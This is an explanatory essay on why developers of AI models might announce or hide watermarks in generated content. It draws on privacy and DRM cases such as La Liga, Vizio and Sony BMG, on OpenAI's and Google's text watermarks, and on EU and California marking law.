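Here f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of the two peaks, and t₂ − t₁ is the time between them. If the software uses 10 bits for each number, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about a billion, compared with 1,024 for the frequency of a single peak. A database stores each combination with the song's name and when it occurs in the song.

When someone records a clip in a noisy café, the service computes the same kind of numbers from the clip and looks them up. Some will match the wrong songs by chance, so the service also checks the timing. Suppose a pair of peaks occurs 62 seconds into a song and 3 seconds into the clip, a difference of 59 seconds. If this is the right song, the other correct matches will also differ by 59 seconds, because the clip began at that point in the song. Chance matches give scattered differences. The service names the song with the most matches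 that share one difference. Wang reports that the system could identify a short segment from a database of more than a million tracks.

The recording contains nothing extra, so a record company has no mark to disclose. People who open Shazam also know the phone is listening, because they asked it to. Disclosure becomes a problem when a device listens or watches without being asked.

### The microphone in La Liga's app

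La Liga, Spain's professional football league, used audio fingerprints to look for bars that showed its matches without paying for a commercial licence. It estimated that piracy cost it €400 million a year. On 8 June 2018 it released an update to its official Android app, which millions of people used for scores and news. The update let the app switch on a phone's microphone during matches to check whether a broadcast was playing nearby, and use the phone's location to identify where. According to the law firm Linklaters, the league said that the technology resembled Shazam's and that nobody could turn the resulting hash back into sound.

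The league had told its users at least once. The app showed a separate box where they could agree to the use of the microphone and location to detect fraud, and the phone's operating system also asked for permission. But inspectors from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) found no sign on the screen when the microphone was on, and it could also run while the user was doing something else. *SAN 5864/2021* (2021), a judgment of Spain's National High Court (Audiencia Nacional), reproduces these findings. It also records that, before the launch, an outside adviser had recommended frequent reminders and an icon showing when the app was collecting sound and location. Users got an icon for location, but in January 2019 La Liga told the inspectors that it would not add one for the microphone.

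Press reports appeared almost at once, and La Liga suspended both functions the day after the release. It revised its terms in September. In July 2019 it told the AEPD that it had stopped using the functions at the end of the 2018–19 season. The AEPD had already fined it €250,000, about 0.014% of its 2018 turnover. La Liga called the penalty "unjust, unfounded and disproportionate", as Martin (2019) reported for Reuters, and went to court.

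La Liga argued in part that the app did not handle personal data, because it turned sound into an irreversible code on the phone itself. The judges were not persuaded, pointing out in effect that La Liga had requested consent to process personal data. The system also handled each phone's internet address and a user identifier, although participants in La Liga's privacy meetings before the launch had recommended against collecting such unique identifiers.

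The harder argument was about when users had to be told. La Liga argued that European data protection law requires a company to inform people when they install an app, and that the regulator had invented a further duty to warn them every time the microphone came on. The government's lawyer replied that people forget what they agreed to months earlier. The Audiencia Nacional sided with the regulator in October 2021. The judges thought the app's second function called for particular openness, because people had installed the app to follow football and this function made them the league's collaborators or tools in its fight against piracy. They also couldn't see why a microphone icon would defeat the anti-piracy purpose when a location icon had not.

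Spain's Supreme Court annulled La Liga's fine in July 2024. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1263/2024* (2024), the judges found that the notice at installation had met the law's listed requirements. They agreed that users may forget such a notice, and that the regulator may require an alert whenever the microphone is on. But they found that La Liga could not reasonably have foreseen that requirement, so the regulator should have asked for the alert before fining La Liga for not providing it.

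The listening was only partly secret. A user who read the second box knew that the app might listen, but could not tell whether it was listening at any given moment. The government's lawyer added that more than four million people had downloaded the app but that the function would run for only 50,000 of them, and nobody had said which. No one measured whether users who learned about the listening trusted La Liga less.

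### Vizio's televisions

Vizio, an American television maker, told its customers much less. From February 2014 its internet-connected sets collected a selection of the pixels on the screen, second by second, and matched them against a database of programmes, films and advertisements, much as Shazam does with sound. This worked whether the picture came from cable, an aerial or a DVD. Vizio also installed the software remotely on older sets that people already owned.

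The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, and the state of New Jersey sued Vizio. According to the FTC, Vizio captured as many as 100 billion data points a day and sold viewing histories to advertisers and others. It also passed on customers' internet addresses, which data companies used to add details such as age, income and marital status. Its contracts forbade the buyers to identify people by name. Fortune (2017) reports that Vizio said in its defence that it had never connected viewing data with personally identifying information such as names.

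Vizio called the setting for this tracking "Smart Interactivity". It described the setting as a feature that "enables program offers and suggestions", but the FTC alleged that the feature did not even provide those. Android Central's *Vizio fined $2.2 million by the FTC* notes that the feature was on unless an owner opted out, and credits the news organisation ProPublica, which had reported on the tracking in 2015. Vizio had disclosed that the feature existed without telling customers what it did. A user who came across the setting might have been less suspicious than one who found no setting.

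In February 2017 the FTC announced that Vizio had agreed to settle. The company had to pay $2.2 million, delete the data it had collected before March 2016, obtain clear consent in future and have its privacy programme assessed every two years. The case covered 11 million televisions, so the payment came to 20 cents a set. The order to delete the data and ask permission may have mattered more to the company than the money.

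Several people who commented under the FTC's account of the case wrote that they would never buy a Vizio again. The comments show that some customers were angry, but the commenters aren't a representative sample of television owners, and nobody checked what they bought next. As with La Liga, there is no before-and-after measurement of trust.

### Hidden software on Sony BMG's discs

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, was selling music CDs that put software on customers' computers to limit copying. It used two programs from outside suppliers. One, XCP, was on 52 albums and about 4.7 million discs. It contained a rootkit, which is software that conceals files from a computer's owner and operating system. XCP hid any file whose name began with a certain prefix, so virus writers could use it to hide their own files.

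F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, warned Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October 2005. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) found no visible response from Sony BMG until the problem became public at the end of the month. On 31 October the security expert Mark Russinovich wrote on a blog that a rootkit detector he was testing had found XCP on one of his machines. Thomas Hesse, the head of Sony BMG's digital business, told an interviewer that "Most people, I think, don't even know what a rootkit is" and asked why they should care. Within days, a malicious program that tried to use XCP to hide itself was spreading by email.

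It then emerged that both programs reported the listener's internet address and a code for the album whenever someone played a disc, although the licence agreement said that the software would collect no information about users. MediaMax, the second program, was on more than 20 million discs. It installed files before showing customers the agreement and left the files in place if customers refused it. The tools for removing the two programs opened new security holes. Sony BMG announced a recall of the XCP discs in mid-November.

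Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* suggests one reason why a company as large as Sony BMG took such risks. It had bought the software from small start-ups, which had little reputation to lose and wanted their programs on as many computers as possible. Sony BMG had much more to lose but probably knew less about how the programs worked. This explains the company's original decision better than its conduct in the four weeks after F-Secure's warning.

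MediaMax also used a watermark, which its software read to recognise a protected disc. Halderman and Felten noticed that the software always checked a point about five seconds into a track. They then compared three editions of one album, *Contraband* by Velvet Revolver. The European and Japanese recordings were identical, but the American one differed slightly in certain places, and from those differences they worked out the whole mark. It changed only the three least significant bits of certain audio samples, over about 0.4 seconds. Like the DocuColor dots, it relied on outsiders not knowing the layout. An outsider who suspects a watermark in a chatbot's answers usually has no unmarked edition to compare, so Gloaguen and colleagues had to look for patterns across thousands of answers.

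The complaints that Mulligan and Perzanowski collected from customers and musicians were about the software, not this inaudible mark. People objected to a program that weakened their computers, reported on them and was hard to remove. The band My Morning Jacket sent more than a hundred unprotected copies of its own album to dissatisfied fans.

The recall cost Sony BMG about $6.5 million, or roughly $1.40 a disc, and the company spent millions more settling lawsuits. Its sales are the closest thing in any of these cases to a measure of how customers reacted. On 2 November 2005, *Get Right with the Man*, an XCP album by Van Zant, was number 887 in Amazon's music chart. The next day, after reviews on the site had warned shoppers about XCP, it fell to number 1,392, and by the Thanksgiving weekend it was number 25,802. Its sales hardly changed in ordinary shops, where customers saw no such reviews.

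Mulligan and Perzanowski conclude that customers who knew about the software avoided it, and the contrast between Amazon and the shops supports this. The largest fall is weak evidence, however, because the recall was under way by Thanksgiving. The smaller fall came before the recall, but it covers one day and one album that was already six months old. The figures also don't show whether shoppers avoided the discs out of distrust or to protect their computers. Even a shopper who didn't mind Sony BMG's secrecy had good reason to avoid a disc that exposed a computer to attack.

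### Photographs with open records

Digital cameras have openly attached information to their pictures since the 1990s. The usual format, EXIF (Exchangeable Image File Format), records the camera model, exposure settings, time and, if the photographer has allowed it, location. EXIF is a published standard, camera manuals mention it, and ordinary photo software displays it. Owners can usually switch off the location or remove it before sharing a picture.

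People can overlook the location data in photographs even when it is documented. In December 2012 the magazine Vice was travelling with John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, who had gone into hiding from the police in Belize. It published a phone photograph of him with the coordinates still in the file, and readers found that he and the journalists were in Guatemala. The phone's maker had not hidden the feature, and anyone could have looked it up, but the journalists had not thought about it. People can be just as surprised by a feature disclosed in a manual or help centre as by an undisclosed one, although they have less reason to feel deceived.

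EXIF data is also easy to alter, because the file contains nothing to verify it. Anyone can change the time or place with free software. Camera makers have therefore started to add C2PA credentials, the signed metadata that some AI companies attach to generated images. The camera holds a certificate and signs the record as it saves the photograph. Leica put the feature in its M11-P in 2023 and advertised it. Camera makers can sell the mark as a feature because customers such as news photographers want to prove that a picture is genuine.

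Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with a software update in August 2025. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed publicly that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture containing an image the camera had not taken, so a false picture could carry a genuine signature. Nikon suspended its authenticity service in September and then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service.

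The system's openness made this failure easier to find and deal with. Nikon had told customers what a signature was supposed to prove, and anyone could check one with public tools, so Horshack could show others that the camera had signed something it shouldn't have. Nikon could also revoke the certificates. Photographers who had never used the multiple-exposure mode lost theirs too, but if the certificates had stayed in force, editors would have been relying on signatures that Nikon knew were unreliable.

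Nikon acted within days of a public demonstration, while Sony BMG did nothing visible for almost four weeks after a private warning. Nikon looks somewhat better in this comparison than it should, because its service was new, it had few users to disappoint, and it had no discs to collect from shops. The flaw was also already public when Nikon responded, so the episode doesn't show how it would have handled a private report. Nobody surveyed photographers or news readers on whether the revocation made them trust Nikon's credentials more because the company had admitted the fault, or less because the fault had existed.

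### How far the cases compare with AI text

| What was marked or recognised | Who knew | How it came out | Measured consequence | Where the comparison with AI text fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages from colour laser printers | Manufacturers, some governments and readers of a patent | A Dutch investigation and a magazine report in 2004, then EFF's decoding in 2005 | None; no one measured trust | The dots record a serial number and a time, while a zero-bit text watermark carries no message |
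| Broadcasts near phones with La Liga's app | Users who had read the consent box, though they couldn't tell when the microphone was on | Press reports within a day of release | A €250,000 fine, which the Supreme Court annulled; no one measured trust | The app collected sound from a person's surroundings, while a text watermark collects nothing |
| Programmes on Vizio's televisions | Vizio and its business partners; owners saw only a vague setting | ProPublica's reporting in 2015 and the lawsuit in 2017 | A $2.2 million settlement and deletion of data; no one measured trust | Vizio sold people's viewing histories |
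| Computers that played Sony BMG's discs | The supplier, and Sony BMG from 4 October 2005 at the latest | Russinovich's blog post | A recall costing about $6.5 million, and a fall in one album's Amazon rank; no one measured trust directly | The hidden software exposed computers to attack |
| Photographs with EXIF data | Anyone who looked | It was never secret, but some people noticed it too late | None; no one measured trust | Photographers can read the data and remove it |
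| Photographs signed by Nikon's Z6III | Customers, because Nikon announced the feature | Horshack's public demonstration of the flaw | Revocation of every certificate; no one measured trust | A pasted paragraph has no certificate that its maker could revoke |

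## Why would a developer announce a mark or keep it secret?

A developer that wants to discourage students from handing in machine-written essays has to tell them about its watermark, but one that wants to catch a rival copying its model does better to keep the mark secret. The choice also depends on how many customers would leave over an announced mark and how likely a secret one is to be discovered. OpenAI had a working text watermark by late 2022 but did not use it for years. According to the watermark's designer, the company mainly feared losing customers to chatbots without one.

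### What the mark is for

A mark can deter people only if they know about it. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort". An announced mark could therefore deter many of them, even if a determined person could get round it. Someone also has to be able to check for the mark. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson complains that Google restricted access to its text detector so heavily that the watermark was of limited use to professors.

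The public can check content for a mark only if the developer both announces the mark and opens the detector. In May 2026, OpenAI previewed a tool that anyone could use to check an image for OpenAI's marks (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). But the more people can use a detector, the more chances someone has to learn how to defeat it, a problem that *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) discusses as the "detection dilemma".

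The dilemma matters less if the aim is to measure how common machine-written text is. A university could run a detector over a large sample of essays without accusing anyone, much as health officials test wastewater for a disease. A few disguised essays would hardly change the total, and students would have less reason to disguise their work. Susser and colleagues argue that access to a representative sample matters more for this purpose than access to the detector.

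A developer may also want to mark its output so it can filter that text out of its training data, since models trained on too much synthetic text can deteriorate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that only the developer needs a detector for this, and that users are unlikely to know about the mark, so it won't drive them away. The filter would work just as well if users did know, so secrecy isn't technically necessary, but the developer has little to gain from disclosure.

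Keeping a mark secret helps a developer detect distillation, in which another company trains a model on the answers of the developer's model. Some watermarks make a model favour certain words, and a second model trained on its answers can pick up the same preference, which the developer can then test for. A company that knew about the mark beforehand could have trained on something else. Secrecy can also help catch a reseller who passes on a model's answers without permission, if the developer has given each account its own key.

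Even here, secrecy has limits. A warning might prevent some copying, and a developer that wants to accuse a copier publicly must eventually reveal the mark and convince others that it didn't invent the evidence. Liu and colleagues, writing about marks in a model's weights, warn that a dishonest owner could falsify a key to support a claim, and suggest that a neutral platform keep verified records. A developer could register a mark this way without telling the copier.

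A developer might keep a mark secret because its purpose is dishonest. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Liu and colleagues note that a developer could use a watermark to recognise its own model's answers and push that model up the rankings. The trick would stop working once the organisers could detect the mark.

### What an announcement can gain

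An announcement can improve a company's reputation with little effort. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that companies can satisfy public demand by announcing a watermark without giving technical details or letting anyone verify it. OpenAI was fairly open about wanting this benefit. Its Partnership on AI case study, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), lists matching or exceeding other companies' commitments among its goals, "furthering OpenAI's position as a leader in ethical deployment of AI".

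In July 2023, OpenAI and other companies pledged to the White House that they would provide provenance information, watermarks or both for audio and visual content. The pledge did not cover text.

Shared standards also require disclosure, because other companies can't support a secret mark. A social network, for example, can't display a Content Credential unless its engineers know how to read one. OpenAI gives this as a reason for following C2PA's rules.

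Liu and colleagues conclude from the success of Apple's iTunes Store that people will accept a mark in a product they already prefer. From 2003, the store put the buyer's name, email address or account ID in each song file. Apple began removing its copying restrictions in 2007 but kept the buyer's details, so a leaked file could still lead back to a customer. Liu and colleagues call this mark visible because ordinary software for reading MP4 files could display it. Many buyers probably never looked, though, so the store's success is weak evidence that customers knowingly accepted the mark.

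### What an announcement can cost

The most obvious risk of announcing a mark is that customers will leave. "Every company is leery of doing this unilaterally", Aaronson told Axios in January 2025. Customers had many alternatives. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared seven AI companies that July and found a deployed text watermark only at Google DeepMind. The comparison would have missed secret marks, but customers couldn't have considered those when choosing a chatbot either. People can also run an open model on their own computers.

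Some customers have good reason to worry about how others will treat marked text. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) warns that watermarking could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing tool by non-native English speakers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that uses Claude only to tidy, translate or format a press release that a person drafted.

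If Claude corrects only a text's grammar and punctuation, it chooses too few words to leave much of a mark. But it chooses every word of a translation, so a paper that a researcher writes in Spanish and has Claude translate will be as thoroughly marked as one Claude wrote from scratch. The detector can't distinguish the two, and an editor who took a positive result as proof of machine authorship would be wrong about the researcher's paper.

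This stigma comes from detection, so a secret mark causes none as long as nobody outside the company can read it. But a secret mark could be worse than an announced one if the company later made the detector public, because the researcher's old papers would then test positive and the researcher would never have had a chance to choose another translator.

Announcing a mark also warns people who want to disguise machine-written text, and some will rewrite text they would otherwise have left alone. OpenAI reported that its marking method held up well against local changes such as paraphrasing but poorly against wholesale rewriting.

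### Public methods and secret keys

Fear of adversaries doesn't justify keeping a text watermark's whole design secret, because Kerckhoffs's principle of keeping only the key secret works well for these marks. Google published SynthID-Text in a scientific journal and released the code, but outsiders can't run its detector on Gemini's text without Google's key. Aaronson publicly described OpenAI's scheme in November 2022 and wrote that its key would be "known only to OpenAI" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Watermarking text in LLM outputs*).

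A developer can also recover more easily from a leaked key than from a leak of the mark's existence. It can use a new key for future text, but it can't make the mark's existence secret again.

The key protects a watermark against reading and forgery but not against removal. Announcing the watermark therefore has a disadvantage, because someone who knows about it can destroy the pattern by rewriting every sentence, even without the key. But people also rewrite text for ordinary reasons, so a secret watermark will often disappear too.

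A developer can offer a detector without sharing the key. Aaronson suggested a web page where anyone could paste a text and learn whether it carried the mark. OpenAI was wary because an attacker could use the page to check whether changes to a text had made the mark undetectable. That risk is a reason to limit access to the detector, perhaps to schools or researchers, but the company could still announce the watermark.

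### When secrecy pays

These considerations can be written as an inequality. A developer does better with a secret mark than with an announced one only if

Bc − pL > Bd − c

Here Bc is the benefit of a covert mark and Bd the benefit of a disclosed one. The cost of announcing, mostly lost customers, is c. The chance that outsiders expose the secret is p, and L is what the developer loses if they do. Rearranging gives the highest risk of exposure at which secrecy still pays:

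p < (Bc − Bd + c) / L

Secrecy is therefore most attractive when surprise is valuable, announcing is expensive and exposure would do little harm.

Developers can easily underestimate p, because a small monthly risk accumulates. If the chance of discovery is q each month and the months are independent, the chance over n months is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Monthly chance of discovery | Over 6 months | Over 1 year | Over 2 years |
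|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% |

In a hypothetical case, a secret mark would bring a developer $6 million over two years and an announced one $4 million. Announcing the mark would cost $5 million in lost business, and exposure of a secret one would cost $10 million. A 10% monthly chance of discovery amounts to a 92% chance over two years, so the secret mark is worth 6 − 0.92 × 10 = −$3.2 million on average, and the announced one 4 − 5 = −$1 million. Announcing is better than secrecy, but having no mark is better than either. If the other figures stay the same, secrecy beats announcing only if the monthly chance of discovery is below about 4.9%, and beats having no mark only if it is below about 3.7%.

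The formula overstates the benefit of secrecy because it counts all of Bc even if the secret comes out in the second month. With a 10% monthly risk of exposure, the mark would stay secret for about nine of the 24 months on average. If its benefit built up evenly and stopped on exposure, the $6 million would shrink to about $2.3 million. Marks against distillation are a partial exception, since a model that a rival has already trained may still carry the pattern after the secret is out.

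In practice, the chance of discovery in one month isn't independent of earlier months either. A mark that has stayed secret for a year may be unusually well hidden, which lowers the risk in the next month, while a new test or an unhappy former employee can raise it suddenly. Among the earlier cases, printers' yellow dots attracted little public attention for almost two decades, but the press reported on La Liga's microphone within a day. For text, the risk depends heavily on the design, since outsiders can find some popular watermarks by asking the model a few dollars' worth of questions, and others only through a leak.

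L is the hardest quantity to estimate. Sony BMG's recall cost money, but nobody measured how much trust the company lost. The loss would probably also depend on what the secret mark carried. A company caught hiding account numbers in its customers' writing would probably lose more trust than one caught hiding a zero-bit mark.

### OpenAI's withheld watermark

OpenAI hired Aaronson in 2022, and by that November an engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a working prototype that could give a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that employees had spent roughly two years debating what to do with it. "It's just a matter of pressing a button", one person told the newspaper, as quoted by OODA Loop. Staff were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep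 users.

OpenAI surveyed people twice in April 2023, according to the newspaper's account, quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). In one survey, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark "and a rival didn't".

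Some coverage left out the end of that sentence, which matters. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) said that about a third of users would stop using the chatbot, although it later gave the milder wording. The effect on total use depends on how much those users cut back. If 30% of users, each with average usage, cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%. If they cut it by half, it would fall by 15%. People's predictions about their own behaviour are also unreliable, so the survey shows that c was probably above zero, but not how large it was.

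The two surveys are compatible. A teacher who never uses ChatGPT, for example, could benefit from a detector and has no subscription to cancel. Public support was therefore a reason to expect a watermark to benefit society, but OpenAI would have borne the loss if its customers left.

The fear of false accusations may partly reflect the tools people knew when they were surveyed. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that tried to recognise machine-written text by its style, and it withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. The survey took place between those dates. A watermark detector can have a much lower rate of false positives, but OpenAI pointed out that even a low rate produces many errors when many texts are checked. At one error in 100,000, a detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of 100 million human-written texts.

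In its public statement of August 2024, OpenAI mentioned these false positives, circumvention and the effect on non-native speakers of English, but not the risk of losing customers. Aaronson recalls that the leadership worried mostly about that risk. As the designer, he may have found the technical objections less persuasive than the company did, but the survey question and the reported debate among staff support his account. OpenAI may also have been sincere about the worries it stated.

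The decision fits the inequality once "no mark" is included as an option. Announcing a watermark seemed to have large drawbacks. A secret one would not have helped the educators who were asking for help, and Aaronson had already publicly explained how the scheme worked, so people knew what to look for. Outside researchers who later tested GPT-4 found no sign of a watermark.

In early 2024, while OpenAI was holding back its text watermark, it began attaching C2PA metadata to all DALL-E 3 images. Its rivals had made the same public pledge on audio and visual content, which would have made marking images less risky commercially. This comparison supports the idea that companies find it easier to act together, but other differences between images and text could also explain OpenAI's choice. OpenAI said that audiovisual content was widely considered more dangerous, and an image file has room for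 signed metadata that pasted text doesn't have.

### Google's watermark in Gemini

Google went ahead alone, announcing on 14 May in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that it was watermarking text in the Gemini app and website. In October the team published the method and released the code. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers believe theirs was the first text watermark deployed at scale.

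Before relying on the watermark, Google tested whether it made answers worse. Dathathri and colleagues compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no significant difference. This is strong evidence that the marked answers were as good as the others, but the test didn't measure whether people would use Gemini less if they knew about the mark, as OpenAI had asked in its survey.

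Google may have been able to accept the commercial risk partly because it kept its detector closed. A student has less to fear from a watermark that the teacher can't read. Keeping the detector closed therefore lowers c, but it also lowers Bd, because the mark then does little to deter cheating or help the public.

The announcement covered the app and the website but not the API, which programmers use to build Gemini into their own products. In August 2026 the maker of a small online game asked about this on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. The first person to reply wrote that API text carried no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one, but then checked with "the team" and corrected the answer to say that the text was watermarked. Other developers asked when this had started, and someone later replied that Google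 doesn't publish such dates for each model.

Until that correction, the API watermark was in effect secret from developers who relied on the documentation. The mistaken first answer suggests poor communication more than a plan to deceive. A company can publish its method in a leading scientific journal and still fail to tell paying customers whether their text is marked.

### When every rival has to mark

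A common rule can remove the condition in OpenAI's survey that a rival didn't watermark. The earlier figures show why companies may not announce watermarks without such a rule. Suppose two similar companies are deciding whether to announce a watermark. Each would gain $4 million from announcing. If only one announces, it loses $5 million, including $4 million from customers who move to the other company.

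A company that announces a watermark loses $1 million if its rival stays unmarked. If the rival also announces, the company gains $3 million, but it would gain $4 million by staying unmarked and taking the rival's customers. Each company therefore does better without a watermark whatever the other does, so neither announces and neither gains anything. If a rule requires both to announce, the cost c falls from $5 million to $1 million for each, and each gains $3 million.

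Aaronson calls this a collective-action problem and had hoped that California would solve it, but the state's law covered only audiovisual content. European Union law now requires providers to mark text as well. When Anthropic announced its watermark, it told customers that other major developers had signed the same code of practice and would be adding their own, implying that customers could not avoid watermarks by leaving Claude.

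A rule does not remove all of c. Some people will use AI less, or run an unmarked open model at home. If the rule applies in only one region, rivals can still make different choices elsewhere. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide, while OpenAI later extended marking to text for the EU, so a customer in Canada who dislikes watermarks may still have a reason to switch. Companies can also compete while following the rule. Nemecek and colleagues expect many to do the minimum, and a company could reassure nervous customers by making its watermark faint or its detector hard to obtain.

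Lowering c has the least effect on marks whose value depends on surprise. In the illustrative example, secrecy beats announcing only if the monthly chance of discovery is below about 1.5% after the fall in c, compared with 4.9% before. But if a secret mark against distillers were worth $12 million instead of $6 million, it would still be worth more than the announced one even with a 9% monthly chance of discovery. A developer can also do both, announcing a watermark on its text and keeping quiet about another measure, as Anthropic did with the altered line in Claude Code's requests.

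## What does the law require developers to mark and to tell?

Since August 2026, the European Union has required AI companies to mark the text, images, sound and video that their systems generate, and California has required hidden marks in images, sound and video. Neither requires companies to tell users, while they are using the system, that its output is marked. China's rules, which are a year older, expressly require both the mark and an explanation to users. Elsewhere, the main legal limits on secret marks come from data-protection and consumer law, and courts have considered few of those limits in cases about watermarks.

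### The European Union's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text, which requires providers to mark their systems' outputs in a machine-readable format and make it possible to detect that AI generated or altered them. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

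Some outputs need no mark. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) excludes source code, single words and messages that only machines will read. It also exempts grammar correction and translation as minor alterations, but summaries and substantial rewriting need a mark. Article 50(2) does not prohibit companies from marking more than they must, and marking everything is simpler than having software decide which requests are translations. A researcher who has Claude translate a Spanish paper may therefore get a watermark that the law did not require.

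The European Commission treats marking and detection as parts of a single duty, so a provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark has not complied. This makes complete secrecy impractical, because a company can hardly offer a detector without revealing that its output is marked.

Article 50(5) requires providers to give the people concerned the relevant information clearly, "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". Read literally, this could mean notifying everyone who sees a generated paragraph. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes a narrower view, in which the information is the detector's result and first exposure is the moment someone opens the detector to check the content. People who never think of checking are therefore told nothing. This interpretation makes invisible marks workable, but it fits poorly with the ordinary meaning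 of "first exposure", and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. It is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Wilson Sonsini says that signing and following the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign has to show regulators that its own methods are adequate.

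Signatories to the Code normally mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, notes in its commentary on the Code that the Code does not name C2PA but that no other technology fits its description of the metadata. Pasted text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none.

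The European Commission's Code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The 200-word text in the green-list example scored below the detection threshold, so a strict detector may miss the watermark in a passage just over the legal minimum. The Code acknowledges this weakness and lets signatories restrict the text detector to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, until better methods are available.

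Signatories must offer their detectors for free, with an exception for small providers facing heavy use. Where feasible, the detector must show whether its result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Detectors that run as online services must delete submitted content immediately after checking it. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for example through a public signpost in the content that shows which company's tool to use. Until then, a teacher checking an essay may have to try several detectors.

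The Code provides much less for the person whose text carries the mark. Signatories are "encouraged" to explain the marks to users, a word the Code uses for voluntary commitments, while it uses "will" for binding ones. Signatories must document their testing, but for the authorities rather than for users. Their terms or documentation must also prohibit customers from deliberately removing metadata. Anyone who reads that clause learns that the metadata exists, but the clause need not mention watermarks.

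Users have stronger rights over the optional methods, fingerprinting and logging. A signatory that keeps fingerprints or logs of its outputs must show users its logging policy and give them control over what it records and for how long. The rights differ because a log may contain everything the model wrote for someone, while a zero-bit watermark contains nothing about them. Still, the Code's drafters evidently thought it practical to tell users about a hidden measure and give them a say in it.

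The Code also does not rule out a second, secret mark. Signatories need a detector for each technique they use to comply with Article 50(2), and a watermark meant only to catch distillation is not such a technique. The guidelines require a detector for "every marking solution deployed", but define a solution by its purpose of meeting the same duty. A developer could probably announce one watermark, offer a detector for it and keep another secret without breaching Article 50(2).

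### The publisher's visible label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act puts different duties on deployers, meaning organisations and people who use AI professionally. They must visibly disclose deepfakes and label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

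Suppose a local newspaper has Claude write a summary of a council election. If the newspaper publishes the summary unread, it must print a label. If an editor checks the facts and takes responsibility, the newspaper doesn't need a label, but the text still contains the provider's watermark. A reader could then find a watermark in an unlabeled article even though the newspaper and the provider both obeyed the law.

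The newspaper cannot use the watermark in place of a label. The European Commission has said this about deepfakes, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. In its advice on Claude's watermark, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg argues that the same should hold for text. This extends the Commission's guidance only modestly, since Article 50(5) requires clear information in both cases.

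A business can also become a provider without training a model. Barnes & Thornburg warns that a company that builds a vendor's model into its own branded chatbot is very likely the provider of that chatbot. The company may use the vendor's watermark and detector, but it is still responsible for making sure they comply with the law.

### California's hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the first version, which applied to systems with more than a million monthly users and required companies to offer a visible label as an option. On 30 September, an amending law, SB 1000, removed the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label, with immediate effect. Legal summaries from August are therefore out of date on these points.

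The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, now applies to any generative system that the public can use in California. Where technically feasible, the provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that its system creates or substantially alters. The disclosure has to give, directly or through a link to a permanent web page:

- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
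- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content.

This duty does not cover text. The provider must also offer a free public tool that reads the disclosure, although it may limit access to prevent misuse. State and local authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The amended Act drops the option of a visible label. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author worried that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic. That reason has nothing to do with secrecy, but users had also learned something about marking from the option when they made a picture, and the amended Act has no general replacement for it.

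This Act imposes one narrow duty to inform. The public tool may display personal information from a file only if the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that the information cannot be recalled from copies already in circulation. The rule covers only what the tool displays, so Paintbarn, the invented image service whose mark contains the user's account number, could apparently satisfy the Act by keeping the number out of the tool's results. It would still have to comply with privacy law.

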